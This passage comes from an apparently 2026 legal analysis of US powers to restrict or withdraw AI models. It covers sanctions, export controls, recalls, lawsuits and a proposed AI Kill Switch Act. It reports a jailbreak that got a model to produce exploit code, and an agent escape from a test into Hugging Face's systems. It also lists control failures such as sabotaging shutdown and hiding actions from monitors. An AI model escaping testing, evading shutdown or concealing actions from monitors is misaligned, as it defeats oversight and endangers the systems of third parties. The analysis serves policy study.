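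Commerce first used this procedure to ban a company's products in June 2024, against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. It had issued its initial determination in October 2023. Kaspersky had to stop new sales in the United States by July 20 and stop sending updates by September 29. Customers could legally keep using the software, but antivirus software is nearly useless without updates, so most had a good reason to switch. The same kind of order would have much less effect on a downloaded AI model, because the model keeps working without its developer.

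Commerce can also write a rule for a whole class of products. In January 2025 it barred certain Chinese and Russian software from internet-connected cars, starting with the 2027 model year, and certain hardware, starting with the 2030 model year. The rule largely exempts open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect, change and share. Open-weight models differ somewhat, because nobody can read weights as a programmer reads code. Still, the exemption shows Commerce was reluctant to ban freely shared software even when it worried about the software's country of origin.

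The Kaspersky decision and the car rule are both based on IEEPA, as any similar measure against a Chinese model would be. IEEPA's exception for informational materials would apply to that measure.

### Restrictions on Chinese models in late 2026

As of late 2026, the United States restricts Chinese models mainly on government systems, and the public can still use them. The most important federal measure is a Department of Homeland Security order against DeepSeek, a well-known Chinese AI company. The order is dated July 24, but the department made it public only in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, along with other companies' products built with DeepSeek. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order doesn't cover national security systems.

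The order rests on a separate 2018 law rather than IEEPA. That law set up a council to examine risky government suppliers. After the council makes a recommendation, the Department of Homeland Security can exclude the supplier from civilian agencies. The Defense Department and the director of national intelligence can do the same for their own parts of the government, as Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains. Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

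The government's concerns include DeepSeek's servers in China and the possibility that Chinese authorities could get sensitive American data (Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*). These are good reasons to keep officials off DeepSeek's hosted service, but weaker reasons to remove a copy that an agency runs on its own computers. Such a copy doesn't need to contact China, although it might contain hidden flaws. Agencies may also struggle to comply with a ban because the products they buy from other companies can contain DeepSeek models that are hard to track (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*).

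States have followed the same pattern. The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46*, issued in early 2025, bars DeepSeek's apps from state equipment. It also bars anyone from using them on state-run wireless networks, which could cover visitors using personal phones. Texas and New York imposed restrictions at about the same time, and lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas proposed bans on state devices that would have covered other Chinese models too, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

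The Trump administration has repeatedly considered going further. By June 2026 a panel of several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The list restricts exports to the companies on it. Downloading a file from a listed company isn't an export to it, so a listing doesn't seem to block access to open-weight models, although *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes it as effectively blocking American access to a company's technology.

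Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July revived the idea of a wider ban on Chinese AI models. Uko (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that such a ban could be almost impossible to enforce because the weights can be downloaded. By mid-October, the US had still taken no Entity List action over Chinese labs' alleged copying of American models, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

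By November officials were discussing a much milder measure that would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen. The aim was to discourage companies from relying on Chinese AI without imposing restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan had much support. The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) suggests that even the DeepSeek order might influence private companies, since software firms and cloud providers may prefer models they can also sell to the government.

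### The hospital attack

Suppose criminals abroad have used a downloaded Chinese model to disable several hospitals. The Treasury Department can act against them without a new emergency declaration, because President Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015 and later presidents have renewed it. The Treasury can freeze the American assets of foreigners responsible for attacks on critical infrastructure and forbid Americans to deal with them. It must first identify the attackers, which may take weeks. Once a group is sanctioned, a hospital that pays it a ransom can also violate the sanctions.

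If the criminals are Americans working from Ohio, the model may be the only foreign link. A government lawyer could argue that the threat comes substantially from China because the attack depended on Chinese software. That argument is weak if the criminals could have used an American open-weight model instead. But courts have usually deferred to presidents on whether an emergency exists, so the president might well win on this point but lose on the exception for informational materials.

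The government could try to block the model at several places:

| Target | Can the US block it? | Would that stop the attackers? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app and paid service | Probably, though users may invoke the exception | No, they run their own copy |
| Payments to the developer | Yes | No, the download was free |
| American websites that offer the weights | Doubtful under IEEPA because of the exception | No, they already have the file |
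| American cloud companies running the model | Yes for sanctioned customers, less certain for everyone | Yes, if they rent American computers |
| Copies people have already downloaded | The president could try to prohibit their use, but couldn't enforce it | No |

Cloud companies are the most useful target. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so there is a precedent for telling a provider whom it can't serve. An order that names the attackers would be fairly easy to defend, because it denies service to particular people and leaves the model available to everyone else. If the attackers use their own computers or rent them in another country, American officials have to find the machines and ask for foreign help if they need it. IEEPA adds little to that kind of police work.

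Sanctioning the developer would be a much larger step. The Treasury would have to argue that publishing a model that anyone can download amounted to supporting one criminal group, or the president would have to issue a new order. In Alibaba's case, a full freeze would also disrupt a huge retail and cloud business unconnected to the attack. If officials acted at all, they would more likely restrict only the AI service.

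A general ban on the model might also harm the victims. A hospital's security team might need an open-weight model to analyze the attack, as Hugging Face's investigators did in July, and the team would obey the ban while the criminals would ignore it.

A Commerce review under Part 791 would be too slow to help during the attack, since the companies have 30 days to respond. It could help afterwards if the investigation found a hidden weakness in the model. Commerce could then bar hospitals and utilities from installing it, a restriction similar to the one it placed on car software.

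### Publishing and downloading weights as speech

Even if IEEPA allowed an order to take weights off American websites, the order would have to comply with the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed, so the government had to show only that the restriction served a substantial interest and didn't burden much more speech than necessary.

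Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code. People write source code and others can read it, but training produces weights automatically, and people can't understand them without a great deal of analysis. But researchers publish, download and study weights to learn how models work. A court would probably give weights some protection and apply a test like the one in *Corley*.

The developer's Chinese nationality makes little difference, because Americans have a First Amendment right to receive what a foreign company publishes, even though a foreign company acting abroad has no First Amendment rights of its own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. An American website that hosts Qwen can also claim a right to publish it. These rights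 clearly don't cover using the model to break into a hospital's computers.

In the hospital case, the government's interest in saving lives is as strong as it could be. But it would have difficulty showing that removing the file from American websites helps, because the attackers already have the file and sites abroad still offer it. The government could argue this more convincingly in the first hours after a dangerous model's release, before many people had copied it, but it might then have little evidence that the model was dangerous.

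## The export-control order that took two Anthropic models offline

The United States has also used foreign-trade law against an American developer. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline because a Commerce Department letter barred it from giving foreigners access to either model without a license. The public could not use Fable 5 again until July 1. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before. The order worked within hours, but it rested on a doubtful reading of the law.

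### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release (Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

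Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

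Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed a license to export either model to any country or transfer it to any "foreign person", wherever located, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Broadly, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, or any organization not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore covered a customer in Canada, a student in Boston on a visa and some of Anthropic's engineers. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date.

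Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), but Fable 5 was still replying to Simon Willison's script more than four hours after the letter arrived.

### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a fuller public account, which Rozenshtein summarizes. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, but Anthropic refused. Sacks described the jailbreak as serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, and export controls as a reluctant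 last resort.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. When the company later tested other models on the same material, several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic argued that if a jailbreak this narrow justified a recall, no leading developer could release anything new. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

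There are good reasons to take the government's worry seriously. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little to gain from inventing a problem. Officials who have just learned that a safeguard failed once can't know how far the failure extends. Loveless, an export lawyer, was persuaded by the case for stopping access first and settling the technical argument afterwards (*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*).

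But on the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about this jailbreak. It named the models that could do the same thing, while the government has not published its evaluation. If a Chinese model could already find these flaws, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese spies denied them little. A universal jailbreak that unlocked the full hacking ability of Mythos 5 would have been a greater danger, but Anthropic reported on June 30 that nobody had found one.

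The dispute over military uses of Claude made people suspicious of the government's motives. Commerce reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that officials were retaliating, but they had no way to disprove it because the order was an unpublished letter to a single company.

### How the controls came off

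Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, and talks continued almost daily. Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He wrote that Mythos 5 now had appropriate safeguards for certain trusted partners. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give the model to the organizations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Anthropic described the organizations as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The export controls still applied to Fable 5.

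On the same day, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who the partners were. OpenAI had received no known order, but it had just seen an export-control order take two Anthropic models offline.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it would also make Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

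Anthropic also published commitments to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a shared voluntary standard for the industry. Lutnick had mentioned a promise to cooperate on "protocols and standards and releases" in his June 26 letter. Anthropic described its commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so it is hard to tell how much the government gained by issuing the order. The commitments were not formal license terms, but a company is in a poor position to refuse officials' requests while its best product is offline.

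### The two legal grounds in the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses to export "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. To control a new item, BIS ordinarily publishes a rule, often after inviting public comment.

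An is-informed letter is much quicker. BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a named item or transaction, and the requirement applies immediately. BIS has regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and has often followed them with public restrictions, according to Just Security. Nobody disputes that BIS can send these letters, but there is disagreement about what it can put in them.

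Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which covers emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. It lets the secretary of commerce impose interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before.

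That power applies only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", according to the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. Subsection (a) requires a process in which several agencies consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect American research, and whether controls would work. The process must also include a period for public comment. Two models that were three days old can't have been individually identified this way. The government could argue that an earlier, broader identification already covered them. It could also argue that interim controls exist for urgent cases, but the text speeds up only the imposing of controls and still requires the technology to be identified first.

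Section 4817 also forbids the secretary to use this power over anything covered by the exceptions in IEEPA, including the one for informational materials. Harvard Law Review describes that exception as a limit that the export regulations lack. That may be true generally, but Congress wrote the limit into the subsection that Lutnick cited. Anthropic could therefore have made the same argument as a website hosting a Chinese model, with the same uncertain prospects.

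The other provision was 15 CFR § 744.22(b), a regulation on foreign military intelligence. BIS can inform a company that "specific exports" need a license because of an unacceptable risk that the item will be used by, or diverted to, a listed country's military intelligence service. The regulation doesn't require agencies to identify the technology first or invite comments. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* also requires officials to review license applications with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic could apply for licenses but should have expected to be refused.

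### Is a hosted model controlled technology?

The letter applied to the models, so the government first has to show that a model is something the export regulations can control. This is easiest to show for the weights, the file that a thief or a foreign competitor would want. The Biden administration put them on the control list in January 2025, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS doesn't enforce it.

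But Fable 5's weights stayed on the servers that ran it. Controlling only the weights would not have affected customers, and would have affected mainly Anthropic employees who are foreign nationals. Rozenshtein points out that these employees might include some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

Mayer Brown thought this was the first time Commerce had treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Lutnick's letter did not name an item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was needed for. The regulations list "models" as an example of technology, but the word has been there since at least 1996 and did not refer to AI.

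Even if a model counts as technology or software, the regulations exempt software that its owner has published. Harvard Law Review says Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exemption, since Fable 5 was available to the public. The argument seems weak for a hosted model, because millions of people could use Fable 5 but none of them received a copy. The exemption fits open-weight models far better, and it would make an export order against an American open-weight developer harder to defend.

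### Does answering a prompt release the model?

Most of the legal dispute is about deemed exports. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. If an engineer from India reads controlled blueprints in California, the employer has exported them to India. The question is whether a foreigner who sends Fable 5 a prompt and reads the answer has received the model in the way the engineer received the blueprints.

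BIS's past statements suggest not. In a 2016 rule, it explained that a release has to reveal the technology, and that theoretical or potential access isn't enough. A customer of Fable 5 never sees its weights, code or design.

BIS had taken a similar position on cloud computing since January 2009, when a company asked it five questions about renting out computing capacity. BIS answered that this was not an export because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by the company TIMEWELL). It also said the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality. BIS issued further opinions in 2011 and 2014. The 2014 opinion concerned an online store whose customers used cloud software without downloading it, and the lawyer DeButts (2014) concluded that companies could legally offer such services abroad without an export license.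 All three opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

The government can answer that these opinions were about ordinary software and rented computers, and that nobody in 2009 was thinking of a service that can find flaws in a power company's network. An agency can also change its position, but companies had built their businesses around the old one for 17 years, and a private letter is a poor way to abandon it.

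On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS control remote access to an item whose use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. By June it was with the Senate Banking Committee. A narrower Senate version, described by the Office of Senator McCormick (2025), covers users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea who rent servers, processors or storage, and might not apply to chatbots. The House vote is some evidence that BIS lacks this power today, though legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already has.

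Government lawyers have two ways around the problem. One is to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. The lawyers can argue that if enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, selling answers amounts to handing over the model. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source code, yet the regulations expressly exclude it from deemed exports. Distillation is also a reason to stop customers from sending millions of suspicious queries, but not to stop a nurse in Toronto from asking a single question.

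The other argument is that the model's answers are technology under export law. If Fable 5 tells a foreigner how to build cyberattack software that the law controls, the answer may be information needed to develop a controlled item. Anthropic has clearly released that information, because the user is reading it. This is the government's best argument, but it supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick sent, because almost nothing people ask a chatbot involves a controlled item. To justify blocking all access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate the dangerous answers from the rest, so the dispute again depends on how serious the jailbreak was.

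### Can a rule about military intelligence cover every foreigner?

The regulation on military intelligence lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and also covers countries under the strictest US controls, such as Iran and North Korea. It defines a military-intelligence end user narrowly, as an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of the armed services, or the national guard. The "end use" must involve certain kinds of military equipment. Lutnick used this regulation to restrict people from every country, including US allies.

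The government can base an argument on the word "diversion." A Russian officer can open an account from Portugal under a false name, and Anthropic couldn't tell him from a real Portuguese customer. If the company can't identify the users it must keep out, a worldwide requirement may be the only one that works. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about military intelligence a factual basis.

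That would justify some precautions outside the listed countries, but probably not a requirement covering every foreign person. BIS may use the regulation for "specific exports", and a requirement covering all of them does not seem specific. The letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, whose identities the company knew. Lutnick exempted them from the Mythos 5 restriction two weeks later, which suggests that the original order was broader than necessary.

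Together, these problems make it more likely than not that a court would have found the order too broad if Anthropic had challenged it. Anthropic instead complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23, a week before Lutnick withdrew the controls.

### No interagency review, and questions from Congress

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, confirmed at a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said it didn't need one, according to S&P Global (2026). The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licenses, but BIS doesn't need their agreement to send an is-informed letter. Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

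Kessler's answer works for the military-intelligence regulation, which lets BIS act alone. It is much less convincing for section 4817, because Congress required several agencies to help identify the technology.

Two Democratic and two Republican House members had sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the section 4817 process, what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk, and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. They requested a response by June 26, the day of the partial exemption. Kessler's testimony addressed the point about other agencies but left most of the technical evidence undisclosed.

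On August 3, five Democratic senators were still asking what legal authority officials had to demand changes to a model under threat of export controls (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They also asked how companies could contest a restriction, and requested an unclassified answer to both questions within 30 days. They worried that customers who couldn't rely on American models would switch to Chinese ones.

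The threat of restrictions may outlast the order. When Representative Ami Bera asked how officials could make the next company cooperate with Trump's voluntary testing scheme, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. A developer that hears this may not feel free to decline testing.

### What an order about foreigners can't do

The order has a basic weakness as a response to an AI crisis, because export law is about foreigners' access to technology. It can't help much against a Chinese open-weight model that criminals have already downloaded, or when many companies' systems together bring down a market or a power grid. If a developer's agents escape from a test and break into American companies, there may be no export at all, and an order would do little except keep the developer's foreign engineers away from the model while their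 colleagues tried to fix it.

The closest fit is a hosted model that is helping attackers, and even there the June order worked partly by luck. Lutnick never told Anthropic to stop serving Americans. They lost access because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from foreigners. A developer that checked passports or immigration papers at sign-up could comply with a letter like this one by cutting off only foreigners. Other companies now have a good reason to build such a system, since it would let them keep their American revenue under a similar order. An American criminal with a valid passport could then keep using the jailbroken model, and the letter would give Commerce no way to prevent that.

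## The missing US power to order a domestic developer to withdraw a model

No known federal statute expressly authorizes an agency to order a US developer to stop offering a dangerous model to Americans. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July that Congress had not agreed on a federal framework for AI, which leaves state laws and general-purpose statutes. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, contains an express power to withdraw a model.

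The lack of a power to order a model's withdrawal matters most when the developer disagrees with the government about the danger. Suppose attackers are using a hosted model to learn how to break into power companies' networks, and the developer thinks officials are exaggerating the threat. To force the model's withdrawal, officials would have to use a law written for another purpose or persuade a judge to issue an injunction ordering the developer to withdraw it.

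### Recalls of products, cars and medical devices

The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a company to stop selling a product that poses a substantial hazard, but only after offering it a hearing. If the product poses an imminent risk of death or severe injury, the Commission can go straight to a federal court and ask for a recall. Both powers cover only consumer products, which the law defines as articles that people use in places such as homes and schools. A talking toy is an article, so the Commission could try to recall one whose chatbot told children to play with matches. A hosted model is much harder to fit into that definition because the customer never receives an object.

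Courts may soon say more about whether a chatbot is a product. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and caused psychological harm, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). But the plaintiffs rely on state liability law, and a win wouldn't change the federal definition that limits the Commission.

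The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a carmaker to fix a safety defect, including one in software. In February 2023, at the agency's request, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars over flaws in its driver-assistance software, which it fixed with an update sent over the internet. If a carmaker built a general-purpose model into its cars, the agency could make the carmaker repair or remove that feature, but it couldn't stop the model's developer from selling the same model to everyone else.

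Of the three agencies, the Food and Drug Administration has the power best suited to an emergency. If a medical device would probably cause serious harm or death, the agency must order the manufacturer to stop distributing it immediately and to tell hospitals to stop using it. The manufacturer can have a hearing within ten days, but the order is in force before then. Software can be a medical device, depending on what its maker intends it for. A program for reading X-rays qualifies, but a general chatbot usually doesn't, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. A model that helps hackers attack a power company would not be a medical device either.

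### Injunctions against developers and criminals

The Federal Trade Commission is a more promising candidate. It can ask a federal court to halt an unfair business practice before a full trial, and a judge can act within a day or two. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh the injury. In November 2008 the Commission persuaded a federal court in Florida to halt sales of RemoteSpy, a program that let buyers secretly record what other people typed. The injured people were the targets rather than the buyers, so the case is useful against a model that harms people who have never used it.

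But RemoteSpy's seller advertised it for spying. A general-purpose model has many ordinary uses, and a court would have to weigh their benefits. A judge might order the developer to block help with hacking, but would be much less likely to order the whole model taken offline. The Commission would also need evidence. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents on October 14, according to an Axios report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Investigations like this usually take months.

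The Justice Department can sue to stop a fraud that is under way or about to happen. In 2011 it used this power against the unknown operators of Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers that stole banking details. A judge let the government take over the network's command servers and send the malware a command to stop running. The same method could disable a criminal's server, but this method doesn't fit a developer that sells a model openly, because the developer isn't the one committing the fraud.

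Federal injunctions also bind people who knowingly help a defendant violate them. The department could therefore get an order against named criminals, serve it on the developer, and expect it to close the criminals' accounts. The model would stay available to everyone else, including any attackers the government hadn't identified.

### Florida's case and the Public Citizen suit

State attorneys general can also go to court, and Florida's has asked for something close to a halt. James Uthmeier sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to the complaint published by the Florida Attorney General's Office. He also asked the court to declare the sale of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The case was moved to federal court, but a judge sent it back, as Mealey's *Judge Sends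 Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported on September 10.

On September 28, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. The injunction would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The request was still pending in mid-November. According to Bot Mutiny, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had paused training its most capable models after the filing and would not resume without additional safeguards. Eight states brought a separate suit against OpenAI in October.

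Florida seems to have gained a pause in training before any ruling, although that doesn't withdraw existing models. This route has weaknesses as an emergency measure. A state has to show that the company deceived people or treated them unfairly, which is different from showing that its model is dangerous. Disputes over which court should hear the case can take weeks. If a Florida judge ordered a company to stop serving people in Ohio, the company would object that Florida can't regulate business there.

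Private groups are seeking a much broader order. On November 12, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press). The complaint quotes executives' warnings, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

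The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful and unfair business practices. They name five such practices, including deploying systems that hack other people's computers and systems that can escape their developers' control. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. They filed on November 12, and no court had ruled by the next day.

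The plaintiffs face early problems with standing and remedy. California voters amended the Unfair Competition Law in 2004 to require that a private plaintiff have lost money or property. The state's supreme court has since held that an organization can meet this test by spending its own resources to respond to the conduct it is suing over, so the nonprofits have a plausible claim to standing. The remedy is harder to defend. To freeze a whole industry's future products, a judge would have to find that each company is probably breaking the law, and executives' fears about later systems are weak evidence of that. Someone just harmed by a particular model would have a better chance of getting a narrow order against it.

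Another lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to CBS News reporting cited by Bot Mutiny. A developer could therefore be sued for going ahead or for agreeing with its rivals to hold back.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

President Trump's main measure on dangerous models does not compel developers to act. Executive Order 14409, issued on June 2, set up voluntary testing and gave officials 60 days to work out the details. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, calls for a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give officials access for up to 30 days before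 releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with them to choose those partners.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. That wording limits only the order, so it didn't prevent Lutnick from sending his letter ten days later. Another section directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, and it also imposes no duty on the developer.

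The 60 days ended on August 1. Two days later the White House said the framework was finished, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). By September 3 federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The framework was still unpublished a week later (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

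Keeping a test of hacking abilities classified makes sense because attackers could use a published test as a guide, but that reasoning doesn't obviously extend to the start date. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warned that the scheme would miss dangerous models if developers declined to take part, if the definition was too narrow, or if 30 days was too short to find the problem. Even if the scheme works perfectly, the order gives officials who find something alarming on day 29 no power beyond asking the developer to wait.

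### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to let the US government order a domestic developer to withdraw a model on July 23, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require covered companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off particular users, and shut the model down completely. It would apply to AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. It would cover only companies that offer such a system to others through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

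The secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA, could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Outside structured testing, any of these would count:

- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
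- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and could range from suspending one account to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and usage data, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which CISA would then verify. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. Those penalties would be significant even for a large developer, unlike the $10,000 fine under the Defense Production Act.

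A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill doesn't specify when an order expires or what a company must do to get it lifted, the same uncertainty Anthropic faced in June.

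*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes the power as one over AI that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower in that an incident must already have occurred, but broader in that hiding an action or pursuing an unintended goal counts as one even if nobody gets hurt.

The bill therefore fits the problem poorly. If a hosted model is showing attackers how to break into power companies' networks, but nobody has used the help yet, there are no deaths or damage to count. The government could argue that a model tricked past its safeguards is pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. That reading is possible, but the bill's examples describe a system that disobeys its developer or tampers with its own controls, not one that does what a criminal asks.

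The bill may also fail to cover agents that escape from a test, even though such an escape prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could reasonably argue that the break-in no longer counted as testing, because the bill defines one kind of testing, red-teaming, as taking place "in a controlled environment", and a test that has spread to another company's servers is no longer controlled. The model's unreleased status is a bigger obstacle, since the bill covers technology that a company offers to others. CISA could widen that definition by rule, or Congress could do so by adding one sentence to the bill.

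The duty to report also allows delay. A company would have 15 days to tell CISA about an incident, and the secretary can't order a response until someone reports it.

### Rival proposals and their status

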